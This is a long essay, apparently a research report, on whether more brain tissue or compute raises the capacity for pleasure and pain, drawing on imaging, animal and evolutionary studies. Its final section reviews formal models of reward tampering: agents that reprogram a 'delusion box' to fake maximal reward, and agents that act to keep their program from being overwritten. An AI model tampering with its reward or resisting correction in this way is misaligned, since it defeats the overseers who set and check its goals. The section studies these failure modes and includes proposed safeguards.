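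Emerson, Zeidan and colleagues, in *Pain sensitivity is inversely related to regional grey matter density in the brain*, found the opposite in 116 healthy volunteers. Those who felt more pain had less dense gray matter. According to Live Science's *Ouch! Why Some People May Be More Sensitive to Pain*, the volunteers rated the pain of a small patch of skin heated to about 49 °C and had a brain scan a few days later. The two studies conflict even over the same regions. *Individual pain sensitivity is associated with resting-state cortical activities in healthy individuals* lists the areas from each study, and the primary somatosensory cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex appear on both lists with opposite signs.

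The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. They used different measures of pain (the threshold at which it starts, or a rating of how bad a definite pain is) and different estimates of brain tissue from scans (thickness or density). Still, if more tissue meant more feeling as a rule, the relationship should hold whichever measures were used. *Cortical thickness and pain sensitivity in zen meditators* (2010), which compared 17 Zen meditators with 18 other people, also found thicker cortex in less sensitive people, though years of meditation might have changed both thickness and sensitivity.

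Chronic pain seems to fit the rule even less well. *Brain Morphological Signatures for Chronic Pain* reports that patients with every condition it covered had less dense gray matter than healthy people. In *Cerebral Cortical Thickness in Chronic Pain Due to Knee Osteoarthritis*, Alshuft, Condon and colleagues (2016) compared 40 patients with 30 healthy people. Patients who had been in pain longer had thinner cortex, mostly outside the areas that usually respond to pain. Sensitivity to pressure was unrelated to thickness.

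This doesn't show that losing tissue makes pain worse. Long-lasting pain, or the medication and low mood that often come with it, could thin the cortex instead. In *Phenotype Matters*, Dolman, Loggia and colleagues no longer found the association among people with chronic back pain once they accounted for such differences, but with only 14 patients they could easily have missed it. *The Prevalence of Fibromyalgia in Other Chronic Pain Conditions* explains that gray matter can also shrink because its cells shrink, without any loss of neurons, and that it may recover once treatment relieves the pain. These scans are therefore a rough guide to how much computing hardware a person has. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver concluded that the human evidence shows no clear general pattern between brain volume and strength of feeling, which still seems right.

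### Activity within one person

The amount of activity in a brain tracks how much something hurts, at least within the same brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2013) reports four fMRI experiments with 114 people.

In the first experiment, 20 people felt heat on the forearm at four levels, from harmless warmth to strong pain, and rated each one. A learning algorithm then gave every small block of brain tissue in a set of pain-related regions a weight, choosing the weights that best predicted the ratings. To predict pain in someone new, the team multiplied the activity $a_i$ in each block by its weight $w_i$ and added up the results:

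$$\text{signature response} = \sum_i w_i a_i.$$

The predictions correlated 0.74 with actual ratings in people left out of the training. In a second group, the signature distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93 percent sensitivity and specificity. An opioid painkiller cut the signature's response by 53 percent, whether or not the volunteers knew they were getting it. The team also tested 40 people who still felt hurt by a recent breakup. The signature responded much more to heat than to a photograph of the former partner, even though both activated many of the same regions.

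Some of the weights are negative. Suppose two blocks have weights of 2 and −1, and their activity is 3 and 1. The response is 5. If activity rises to 4 in both, total activity doubles from 4 to 8, but the response falls to 4. So the signature doesn't measure the brain's total activity. The negative weights should be interpreted with caution, though. An algorithm can also give a block a negative weight to cancel noise it shares with other blocks, and *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* notes that activity increases with the strength of the stimulus in most of the signature's regions.

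### Comparing one brain with another

If more brain activity meant more pain in everyone, people whose brains respond most strongly to the same heat should feel the most pain. Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) tested this on 101 healthy people aged 14 to 44 in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation*. Participants' pain ratings at 48 °C ranged from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale.

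Lowering the heat by one degree clearly changed both a person's ratings and the response of Wager's signature. Between people, however, the correlation between the signature and the ratings was 0.002. A new model trained on the study's own data did little better (0.13, not significant), and cold pain gave the same null result. People who rated a loud tone as more intense did have stronger responses in the auditory cortex, so the scanner could detect at least some differences between people.

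In a made-up example, Ann's brain signal is twice her pain, and Ben's is twice his pain plus 10. Activity follows pain perfectly within each person, but the person with the stronger signal isn't always the one in more pain.

| | Ann's pain | Ann's signal | Ben's pain | Ben's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 °C | 6 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 48 °C | 8 | 16 | 3 | 16 |

Each person's signal rises whenever their pain rises. But at 48 °C the two signals are equal although Ann's pain is 8 and Ben's is 3, and at 47 °C Ben has the stronger signal and much less pain. Differences in blood vessels, scanners and how people use a rating scale can all create offsets like Ben's. Wager's most accurate test avoided this problem by comparing two scans of the same person to identify only which one showed more pain. *Reduction of inter-individual variance in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Goltermann and Büchel,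 2024) reports that removing some of the variation between people's scans improves the predictions.

People may also differ in which regions they use. Kohoutová, Atlas and colleagues, in *Individual variability in brain representations of pain*, trained a separate pain-predicting model for each person and found that the relationship with pain varied much more between people in some regions than in others. Their data came from 404 people in 13 studies, according to NCCIH's *New Research Shows Variation Among Individuals in Brain Representations of Pain*. Hoeppli and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the scans mostly capture the processing of signals from the skin and miss whatever turns those signals into a particular amount of pain.

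Later work has shown a weak but real relationship between brain activity and pain sensitivity across people. *Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI, sociodemographic, and psychological factors*, by Gim, Lee and colleagues, replies directly to Hoeppli's team. The best evidence comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), whose *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* combined six datasets from China, the United States and South Korea, covering 1,046 people. They trained a model on 199 people who had received the same laser pulses and tested it on 200 others. Its predictions correlated about 0.50 with the pain ratings and explained 24 percent of the variation. It did less well on other kinds of pain, with a correlation of 0.32 for contact heat.

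Zhang's model did worse than guessing the average rating for everyone when it was trained on about 70 people or fewer. With around 100, it explained about 6 percent of the variation, and it became stable only when the full sample exceeded 150. Hoeppli's 101 volunteers were probably too few to detect the effect reliably.

The result gives some support to the idea that stronger responses go with stronger feelings across different brains. It is much weaker evidence about brain size, because Zhang's team measured how strongly each brain reacted, and a brain can react more strongly without being larger. Most of the variation was still unexplained. People with broadly similar amounts of brain tissue rated the same heat anywhere from almost nothing to the top of the scale, which suggests that, within the human range, size has at most a minor influence on how much a given stimulus hurts.

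### Hotspots for pleasure

Much of what researchers know about how brains produce pleasure comes from studies of rats. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does, so researchers use these reactions as a sign of liking. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach describe small "hedonic hotspots" where a tiny injection of an opioid-like drug makes a rat lick its lips much more in response to the same sugar. One hotspot is in the nucleus accumbens and another is in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from it. An injection elsewhere in the nucleus accumbens may make the rat eat more, but it doesn't increase the rat's signs of liking.

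A hotspot that amplifies pleasure in a rat's brain is about a cubic millimeter. If hotspots grow in proportion to the brain, a human one would be about a cubic centimeter, less than a thousandth of the whole brain. Nearly all the additional tissue in a larger brain could therefore go to vision, movement or memory and leave the hotspots unchanged.

Hotspots also depend on one another. When researchers block opioid signals in one of the two, a drug injection in the other no longer increases liking. Enlarging only one part of the circuit might then achieve nothing, because the unchanged part would still limit the response. However, nobody has shown that a hotspot's volume limits how strong a pleasure can be. The injections intensified liking without adding tissue, so the rats had some unused capacity. Changing the chemistry might therefore be a better way to strengthen pleasure than buying hardware.

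### What self-stimulation shows

In Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. With electrodes in some places, especially around the septal area near the middle of the brain, they pressed hundreds of times an hour, but they soon gave up when the experimenters turned off the current. The rats seemed to have found pleasure with no limit. Food becomes less attractive as an animal fills up, but the current bypassed the signals, from the stomach and elsewhere, that normally make an animal stop.

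Pressing a lever shows that an animal wants something, but other evidence is needed to show that the animal enjoys it, for the reasons Robinson and Berridge give. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested rats that ate eagerly when current ran through electrodes in their brains. If the current worked by making food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more at sugar. They didn't, and some of their reactions became more negative.

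The few human cases are hard to interpret but suggest the same conclusion. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself for whole days, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. She reported erotic feelings, so she probably felt some pleasure, but she also felt anxious and at times asked her family to limit her access to the device.

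Lever pressing with no visible ceiling is therefore poor evidence that pleasure has no ceiling. It is better evidence about the second premise of the argument for acquisition, that the agent wants the reward. A brain can keep working for a signal with no natural stopping point, even when the signal brings little enjoyment.

### Signals that rescale

Brains also adjust their reward signals to the rewards available. Philippe Tobler, Christopher Fiorillo and Wolfram Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. Each picture the monkeys saw signalled that they were about to get one of two amounts of juice. The neurons fired more when the larger amount arrived and less when the smaller one did. The same middling amount could therefore produce a burst when it was the larger of the two and a dip when it was the smaller.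 The neurons also became less sensitive when the two amounts were far apart, so the responses were about the same size whatever the gap.

An agent with this kind of signal could become a hundred times richer and, once it expected to be rich, get the same signal as before. The signal probably adapts to expectations because a neuron can fire only so many times a second, and most of that range would be wasted if it had to cover every possible reward.

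Another mechanism, divisive normalization, limits a signal even without any change in expectations. Each neuron's response is its own input divided by the combined input to a whole group of neurons, plus a constant:

$$R_i = R_{\max}\,\frac{V_i}{\sigma + \sum_j V_j}.$$

Here $V_i$ is the value that neuron $i$ represents, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible response, and $\sigma$ is a constant that stops the response from jumping to its maximum when the inputs are small. Suppose $R_{\max} = 100$, $\sigma = 10$ and there are two options, each worth 10. The response to each is $100 \times 10/30$, or about 33. If both options become ten times as valuable, the responses rise to about 48. If both become a hundred times as valuable, the responses rise to just under 50, which they can't exceed while the two options are equal in value.

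Adding neurons to the same group doesn't raise the total response much. With 200 inputs of 10 instead of two such inputs, each response drops to about 0.5 and the total comes to 99.5, which is below 100. But two groups that normalize separately could reach almost 200 between them. As with Bostrom's insulated wires, the effect of extra hardware depends on whether it works independently of the existing hardware.

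It is uncertain how far any of this applies to pleasure, because the dopamine results concern a signal for learning and wanting, not for liking. People get used to good fortune, which could mean that pleasure rescales too, or that they notice the good fortune less. These mechanisms are reasons to doubt that a larger brain of the usual kind would automatically have more reward. They don't establish a limit for every possible mind, because a designer of artificial minds could raise $R_{\max}$ or leave out the division.

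### From human brains to much larger minds

Rating scales can miss differences in how strongly people feel, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. In two of Zhang's datasets, the top of the scale was "the strongest sensation imaginable". Suppose a larger brain doubled the strength of every feeling, including the strongest one its owner could imagine. A burn rated 4 out of 10 would still be rated 4, so a study based on ratings would find no effect of brain size even though the burn hurt twice as much.

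Hoeppli's team has good evidence that ratings reflect real differences in experience and not just habits of reporting. Highly sensitive people, for example, needed a smaller rise above 43 °C before they reported more pain. This shows how quickly people move along their own scales, but not whether one person's whole scale is longer than another's. The argument about compute depends on the length of that scale, which is the intensity range, or the span from the worst to the best feeling a mind can have.

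Even if we treat ratings as absolute, human brains vary little in size. Brain volume has a standard deviation of very roughly 10 percent of the average. If pain were proportional to volume, a person one standard deviation above average would rate Hoeppli's 48 °C heat at about 4.3 instead of 3.9. Ratings of that heat had a standard deviation of 2.6, so the correlation between brain volume and pain would be only about 0.15. A study would need around 350 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation, or about 1,500 if pain grew with the square root of volume. Most of the studies of pain and brain structure had 35 to 116 participants, so they could have missed either relationship. UK Biobank has enough people, but Jamshidi's analysis of it adjusted for head size and used a satisfaction score.

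Even a precise result for humans would cover only a small range of brain sizes. If strength of feeling barely changes with size between 1.1 and 1.4 liters, it could still rise more steeply in a mind a thousand times larger, and if it rises within that range, it could level off later. People with bigger brains also have the same basic layout as everyone else, with the extra tissue spread across many regions. The designer of an artificial mind could put all the new hardware into whatever produces pleasure, or none of it, and no group of human volunteers differs in that way.

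## Comparisons between species and evolutionary models of pleasure and pain

Animals vary far more in brain size than people do. Among mammals alone, the largest brains are over 100,000 times the size of the smallest. But animals can't rate their feelings on a scale, so any estimate of how strongly they feel must rely on indirect evidence and on theories about what feelings are for.

### Counting neurons

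The simplest proposal is to weight an animal's welfare by how many neurons it has. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested this as "a very rough heuristic" in a draft of the book *What We Owe the Future*. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so

$$\frac{86{,}000{,}000{,}000}{220{,}000{,}000} \approx 390,$$

and a unit of chicken welfare counts for about 0.0026 units of human welfare.

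Shriver applies this to a choice between helping ten people and helping 5,000 chickens, where the help would raise each person or chicken from 6 to 8 on a ten-point welfare scale. The people gain 10 × 2 = 20 units. The chickens gain 5,000 × 2 × 0.00256, or about 25.6, so the chickens should get the help. Shriver's report gives 12.8 for the chickens and favors the people because of a multiplication error. The two options would be equally good with about 3,900 chickens.

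If capacity for pleasure were proportional to neurons, an agent could double its capacity by doubling its number of neurons. However, putting the same hardware into one large mind instead of many small ones would not increase total capacity, since 390 chicken brains would together have the same capacity as one human brain.

Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, so weighting pain in proportion to neuron count would make an elephant's pain matter three times as much as a person's. Few people believe this, which weakens one of the main arguments for neuron counts, that they match common intuitions about which animals matter more. Their disbelief doesn't refute the proposal, because nobody has an independent measure of how much an elephant feels. Shriver also doubts the intuitions themselves, since ranking animals by cuteness would match many of them too.

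We would need to know which neurons contribute to pleasure and pain if a defender of neuron counts wanted to leave out those that an elephant needs just to sense and move a large body. The total number of neurons would then no longer be very informative.

### More neurons without more feeling

Shriver's main objection is that a brain can gain neurons without changing what it does. For example, a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire, could replace one direct connection in a network of eight. The network would then have 62.5 percent more neurons but still turn every input into the same output. If each neuron added to the capacity for feeling, that capacity would also grow by 62.5 percent, with no observable effect. Shriver finds this implausible and points out that nobody could test it.

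One argument for using neuron counts is that animal brains prune redundant neurons, so an extra neuron usually has some function. Shriver accepts that this gives neuron counts some support. The argument is weaker for artificial minds, because a badly designed computer can keep useless parts indefinitely.

A useful neuron may have nothing to do with pleasure. The same cell could relay pain, pleasure or neutral information, depending on the circuit it belongs to. The number of active neurons in a circuit also has no fixed relationship to how strongly an animal responds. One behavior might start when a handful of cells fire rapidly, and another only when thousands fire together.

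Theories of consciousness don't settle the question either. In some theories, conscious states are identical to physical states of the brain. More of the right tissue might then mean more feeling, but only part of the brain would count, because much of experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In functionalist theories, a state is a pain because of its causes and effects, and circuits of very different sizes can share these. According to Shriver, most leading theories include no claim about how the number of neurons affects consciousness. This leaves the case for neuron counts incomplete, but it isn't evidence that the number makes no difference.

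The strength of a feeling might instead depend on the proportion of neurons that are active. Suppose an insect has 100,000 neurons and a tenth of them respond to an injury, while a person has 86 billion and a hundredth of them respond. The person's pain would be 86,000 times as strong if strength depends on the number of active neurons, but the insect's would be ten times as strong if it depends on the proportion. An agent that enlarged every part of its brain equally would have much stronger feelings if number matters, but no stronger if proportion does. Schukraft found little evidence that intensity depends on proportion, or that small brains tend to have a larger share of their pain neurons active at once.

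Shriver considers the pattern of activity a better candidate, partly because the brain signature that predicts pain in human scans includes decreases in activity as well as increases. If pattern is what matters, extra neurons help only when they make new patterns possible.

Neuron counts are also a rough measure of compute. How much a brain can process per second depends on the connections between its neurons, how far and how fast signals travel, and how much energy the tissue can use. Small brains can sustain more computation per gram, so a brain with fewer neurons could in principle process more than a larger one.

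Still, Shriver concedes that every capacity relevant to welfare needs some minimum number of neurons. To feel pain, for example, an animal probably has to represent its body, register how bad an injury is and connect this to behavior. Shriver also grants that extra neurons generally increase processing power, and that neuron counts would be an improvement for an economist who currently gives animals no weight. Shriver recommends using them as one measure among several.

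The minimum compute required could be quite low. In a summary of Shriver's report, Rethink Priorities notes that bees can play and recognize objects across different senses, which researchers once thought required a large brain. If compute matters mainly because a mind needs enough of it to support certain abilities, an agent that already has those abilities would get little extra pleasure from a larger computer.

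### Intelligence can strengthen or weaken feelings

Schukraft's 2020 report, *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species*, distinguishes the range of intensity that is possible for an animal from its characteristic range, which is what is common for its species. For example, pigs and chickens might both be able to reach 100 on some scale of pleasure, but pigs might often reach 90 while chickens rarely get past 10. The characteristic range matters most for farm policy, but the possible range matters more for an agent that can alter its own mind, because it could seek out states that ordinary life almost never produces.

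Intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and several of them could push the range in either direction.

| Ability | How it might weaken feelings | How it might strengthen them |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the past and future | Knowing that a pain will end | Dreading a pain before it starts |
| Reasoning about causes and fairness | Accepting an injection for the sake of health | Resenting an injury as unjust |
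| Controlling attention | Focusing on something else | No clear way |
| Learning quickly | Needing only a mild signal to learn | No clear way |
| Self-awareness | Looking forward to one's own relief | Fearing one's own death |
| Complex emotions and social bonds | Taking comfort in company | Love, loneliness and depression |

Some human evidence supports these effects. People who are better at ignoring irrelevant information tend to be less sensitive to pain in experiments, and anxious anticipation can make pain worse. A 2011 study found that people with severe depression lost about 80 percent of their well-being on average, nearly twice the loss from extreme pain or discomfort. This suggests that a mind capable of complex emotions may be able to suffer more than one with only physical pains. Schukraft thinks emotional complexity generally widens the range, but doesn't reach a general conclusion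 about intelligence.

Suffering might not rise or fall steadily with processing power. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar speculates that the worst-off animals are those with a rudimentary sense of time, because they can dread pain but can't comfort themselves with the thought that it will end. If so, more processing power would make suffering worse up to a point and milder after that.

Schukraft concludes that humans probably feel pleasure and pain over roughly the same range of intensity as other mammals, because the brain regions involved in emotion, and the chemistry they use, are very similar across mammals. Mammal brains vary greatly in size, so a shared range would be good evidence that size has little effect on intensity. But Schukraft infers the shared range from similar anatomy, and species with similar anatomy could still differ in the maximum intensity they can feel.

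### Putting numbers on the range

Later work at the same organization tried to estimate how other species compare with humans. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, by Bob Fischer, defines a welfare range as the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have. If pleasure and pain are all that matters for welfare, this is the same as an intensity range. The team worked in four steps:

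1. They made assumptions about what pleasure and pain are for, such as learning and weighing options against each other.
2. They listed over 100 traits that might indicate differences in those functions.
3. They searched the literature for evidence of each trait in 11 farmed species.
4. They combined the results using several models and ran simulations to represent the uncertainty.

They then adjusted the results for the probability that each species is sentient (able to have feelings) and for possible differences in how fast it experiences time. Some of the results are below, with the human range set to 1.

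| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.52 | 0.005 to 1.03 |
| Chickens | 0.33 | 0.002 to 0.87 |
| Octopuses | 0.21 | 0.004 to 1.47 |
| Bees | 0.07 | 0 to 0.46 |
| Salmon | 0.06 | 0 to 0.51 |
| Shrimp | 0.03 | 0 to 1.15 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.07 |

Humans have 390 times as many neurons as chickens, but the median estimate of the range for chickens is about a third of the human range. That is about 130 times what it would be if range were proportional to neuron count. If a single power law connected the two species, doubling the number of neurons would widen the range by only about 14 percent. The real effect of size could be even smaller, because part of the gap between the two ranges reflects doubt about whether chickens feel anything.

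The estimates are very uncertain, though. The 5th percentile for chickens is slightly below the neuron-count figure, and the 95th is close to the human range. Fischer calls the estimates placeholders. He gives a probability of 0.65 that the ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten, assuming that the animals are sentient and that only pleasure and pain matter.

Some of the results also follow from the method. The team scored each trait as present or absent, so an animal that barely has an ability scores the same as one that excels at it. They assumed no difference between species unless they could cite evidence for one, which tends to make the ranges more similar, although treating missing data as evidence of a narrower range has the opposite effect. The estimates put bees above salmon, which Fischer himself finds implausible, but he kept the result because the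 team had no principled way to correct it.

The method also provides little evidence about minds larger than ours. It compares animals with humans on a list of known traits, and it uses average human welfare in full health as the best human state, rather than the most intense pleasure a person could have. A designer would need evidence about that upper limit to judge whether a brain a thousand times larger could feel more.

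### Range and resolution

Rethink Priorities' list of traits includes signs that an animal makes complex decisions. Better decisions often require detecting small differences in value, but an animal can detect them without having stronger feelings. A mind's *resolution* is how finely it can distinguish between levels of feeling within its intensity range.

Suppose an animal can feel eleven levels of pain, from 0 to 10, and evolves the ability to distinguish 101 levels. In an unpublished draft that Shriver discusses, the philosopher Henry Shevlin describes two ways this could happen. On the "compression" account, the levels become 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, so the worst pain stays the same. On the "expansion" account, they continue in whole steps up to 100, so the worst pain is ten times as bad. Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer expansion.

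The two animals could behave identically, since both can rank 101 different injuries and respond to each appropriately. Even a very detailed study of their choices might not reveal which one suffers more. A larger brain can have more distinct states, so extra compute plausibly allows more levels of pain. It is easy to mistake these additional levels for a wider range of intensity.

Recent cost-benefit accounts try to explain why any animal would evolve extreme pain when a milder signal could serve the same purpose. Extreme pain reliably overrides other urges, so an animal in a fire will stop eating and run. It may also leave an unforgettable memory of the danger, which is most useful to animals that live long enough to apply it. But mild pain could also trigger immediate escape if the brain gave it top priority. If intense pain takes more energy or disturbs the whole body, selection should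 favor milder pain wherever it works.

One reasonable objection is that excess pain might persist by chance, because pain that is stronger than necessary does almost no further harm to an animal that is about to die. False alarms would create some pressure against it, because an animal that collapses in agony over a harmless scratch is worse off. The more serious problem is that nobody knows whether stronger feelings require more energy or more neurons. A person's brain usually responds more strongly as a pain gets worse, but this doesn't show that a species with more intense pain needs more of either than one with milder pain.

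Schukraft offers a broader argument that feelings can be neither too weak nor too strong. Feelings too faint to notice would motivate an animal poorly, and feelings that were always overwhelming would leave it unable to function. One reply is that only relative strength matters, since an insect whose feelings were all a thousand times weaker than ours could still rank them and make the same choices. Schukraft answers that motivation and intensity normally go together, so anyone who thinks insects feel very faintly has to explain why insects are an exception. The reply is partly right, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change an agent's choices. But it assumes that the insect can tell its faint feelings apart without error, and a well-known economic model shows what changes when it can't.

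### Why happiness might be bounded and relative

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as a measuring instrument that animals use to compare their options. In the model, which a 2005 draft of the paper explains in detail, an animal chooses the action it expects to bring the most happiness. It gets some output $y$, such as an amount of fruit, which depends partly on luck, and then feels happiness $V(y)$. Natural selection favors the function $V$ that leads to the most output.

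This is difficult because happiness is limited to a range, here 0 to 1, and the animal can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount $\varepsilon$.

Suppose one tree yields 10 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 8, each with a standard deviation of 2, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 pieces, the expected difference between the trees is only 0.02, so the animal can't tell which is better. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 9 pieces, the better tree yields at least that many about 69 percent of the time and the worse tree about 31 percent. The expected difference is then 0.38, which the animal notices easily.

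The general argument is similar. The difference in expected happiness between a better and a worse choice is

$$\int V(y)\,\big[f(y \mid \text{better}) - f(y \mid \text{worse})\big]\,dy,$$

where $f$ is the probability density of each output. With $V$ restricted to values between 0 and 1, this is largest when $V$ equals 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else. For the kinds of luck in the model, that means a single jump. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the best place for the jump approaches the output that the animal should expect if it chooses well.

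That threshold has to move when conditions change. If the trees yield 60 and 58 pieces in a good season, both nearly always pass a threshold of 9, and the animal again can't tell them apart, so the threshold should move to about 59. When today's conditions carry over from yesterday, yesterday's output is the best guide to where the threshold should be, so the animal feels happy only if it does better than yesterday. When neighbors share the same weather, their average output is informative too, so happiness also depends on beating that average.

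Rayo and Becker assume that happiness has a ceiling, which they justify by the brain's finite number of neurons, and derive from this that happiness is relative. Their model therefore doesn't prove that evolution makes happiness bounded, though *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) cites them among the sources for the idea that limited neuron firing rates put a ceiling on subjective value. Without the ceiling, selection would favor an ever steeper happiness function, because multiplying all happiness by a large number makes small differences easy to notice. Rayo and Becker's draft also allows that a brain could evolve a wider range by devoting more resources to its reward centers. As long as those resources are useful elsewhere, selection will also favor better use of the existing range.

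The model therefore somewhat supports the idea that more hardware could widen the range. But its results are the same for any finite ceiling, so they don't show how high the ceiling is or how quickly it would rise with more neurons.

In this model, an animal that has to beat yesterday's output never gets more than 1 unit of happiness, and its average happiness stays the same however rich it becomes. Yet it always has a reason to want more, because the amount that satisfied it yesterday won't satisfy it today. *The pursuit of happiness* describes people caught in a similar cycle of endless wants. An agent with bounded happiness can therefore keep wanting more resources, even though they bring no lasting gain.

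If an animal's threshold for pleasure depends on its own past output, an animal that understood this might hold back today so that tomorrow's success feels better. Comparison with neighbors isn't always useful. In the evolutionary simulations in *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (Gao and Edelman, 2016), agents whose well-being fell when their neighbors did well had more trouble surviving, especially when food was scarce.

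### Why pain may be stronger than pleasure

Rayo and Becker's happiness function has an upper and a lower limit, but their model doesn't determine whether the best feelings are as strong as the worst. Shulman and Bostrom argue that in humans the worst are probably stronger, because an animal can lose its chances of reproducing much faster than it can gain new ones. A few moments in a fire can kill it, while no single meal or mating makes nearly as much difference per second.

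To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an animal would have, on average, four more offspring. If ten seconds in a fire would kill it, each second of burning reduces that number by 0.4. If it would starve after missing 90 meals and each meal takes 20 minutes, each second of eating preserves about 0.00004 offspring. A second of burning therefore affects reproduction roughly 10,000 times as much as a second of eating, so selection should favor intense pain from burning more strongly than intense pleasure from eating.

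The argument assumes that stronger feelings produce stronger responses. Pain only has to be strong enough to outweigh whatever else the animal wants, so the argument doesn't imply that burning feels 10,000 times as bad as eating feels good. The argument is hard to test without a common scale for pleasure and pain, but it fits with other limits on human pleasure. How much we enjoy food depends on how hungry we are, boredom and tolerance weaken repeated pleasures, and the pleasure of high status is scarce because not everyone can have high status.

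If Shulman and Bostrom are right, a redesigned brain might feel pleasure as intense as the worst suffering without being any larger. However, nobody has shown that rewiring the circuits that produce extreme suffering could make them produce equally intense pleasure.

### From evolved ceilings to designed minds

If animals' feelings are limited because stronger ones wouldn't have helped them reproduce, a designed mind need not have the same limit. An engineer could remove boredom, or keep the threshold for happiness from rising with success. The limits in animals are therefore weak evidence that a designed mind's pleasure would reach a maximum.

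Comparisons between species are weak evidence that a bigger computer would increase an agent's capacity for pleasure. An agent that wanted more pleasure and could change its own design might gain far more by removing an evolved restriction, or one its designers had copied from animals, than by buying hardware. Extra hardware would become important only once the agent had improved its design as far as it could, and the comparisons don't show whether its maximum pleasure would keep rising with size after that.

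Some restrictions on pleasure might still be useful in a machine that chooses between options by how good they feel. If it could distinguish feelings with only limited precision, it would face the same problem as the animal in Rayo and Becker's model, and constant bliss would leave it unable to tell good options from bad ones. But a designer could have the machine compare options using an ordinary number while keeping its pleasure high throughout. This may not have been possible in animals, if feelings guide their behavior.

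The same freedom makes extreme suffering easier to create. In an animal, long-lasting agony interferes with eating, healing and reproduction, so selection tends to limit it. In software, a penalty of a million takes about as much memory as a penalty of ten. If a designed mind's suffering grew with the size of its penalties, its designers could make that suffering much worse without using more compute, though a larger penalty doesn't necessarily mean a worse feeling.

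## Formal models of agents that seize their own reward signal

A machine can pursue a high reward number without feeling anything. If it chooses every action to raise that number, its best plan may be to take control of whatever sets it. Computer scientists have used formal models to work out what such a machine would do, and whether it would still have a use for more resources after taking control. These models treat reward as a stored number and assume that the agent seeks it, which may not be true of the AI systems that companies train today.

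### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put a filter between an agent and its environment. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through this "delusion box", and the agent can reprogram the box at every step. They based the agent on AIXI, a theoretical design that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it is a convenient model of an agent with unlimited intelligence.

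Rewards in the model run from 0 to 1, so a reward-seeking agent would like to program the box to report 1 forever. It first has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full 1 at every step. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

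$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns an average reward of 0.5 from honest work needs at most 67 percent confidence before it tampers, and one that earns 0.9 needs at most 91 percent. Giving an agent high reward may delay tampering but doesn't prevent it unless the agent already gets the maximum.

Two of the other agents in the paper also use the box. One has the goal of making a particular set of observations, and faking them is usually quicker than bringing them about. The other has the goal of predicting its observations correctly, so it uses the box to give itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has made up give it no information about the world.

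An agent that cares about the world itself also has no reason to fake its reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two kinds of agent for a single action $a$:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r, \qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s).$$

Here $B$ is what the agent believes, $s$ is the resulting state of the world, $r$ is the reward it observes and $u$ is its utility function. The observed reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so a false report can't raise its value. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes agents of the second type in reply to Ring and Orseau.

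Somebody has to write the utility function $u$, and nobody knows how to write it for a goal like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the agent treats reward as evidence about a utility function it doesn't know. It can take an action only if the rewards it predicts match those it would expect from its beliefs about that function. Suppose a chess-playing agent has no idea which positions are wins but is certain that a rigged sensor will report a win. Its two predictions disagree, so it isn't allowed to rig the sensor. How to give an agent suitable starting beliefs is still an open problem.

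### From self-delusion to survival

An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step can still lose that reward if the environment can overwrite its program. In the simplest case Ring and Orseau consider, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0.

The original reward-seeking agent now gets 1 at every step for which its program stays intact, and 0 afterward. Ring and Orseau compare it with an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original program. Both agents get the same score at every step, so they behave identically if they have full knowledge of their environment. Faking the reward doesn't impair the reward-seeking agent the way drugs impair a person, because it can leave all other information unchanged.

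An agent doesn't always need to acquire more resources to survive. Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments the survival agent stops exploring. If it suspects that an action would delete its program, it may never try that action again, even if the danger has passed. An agent this cautious could fail to discover most of the resources around it.

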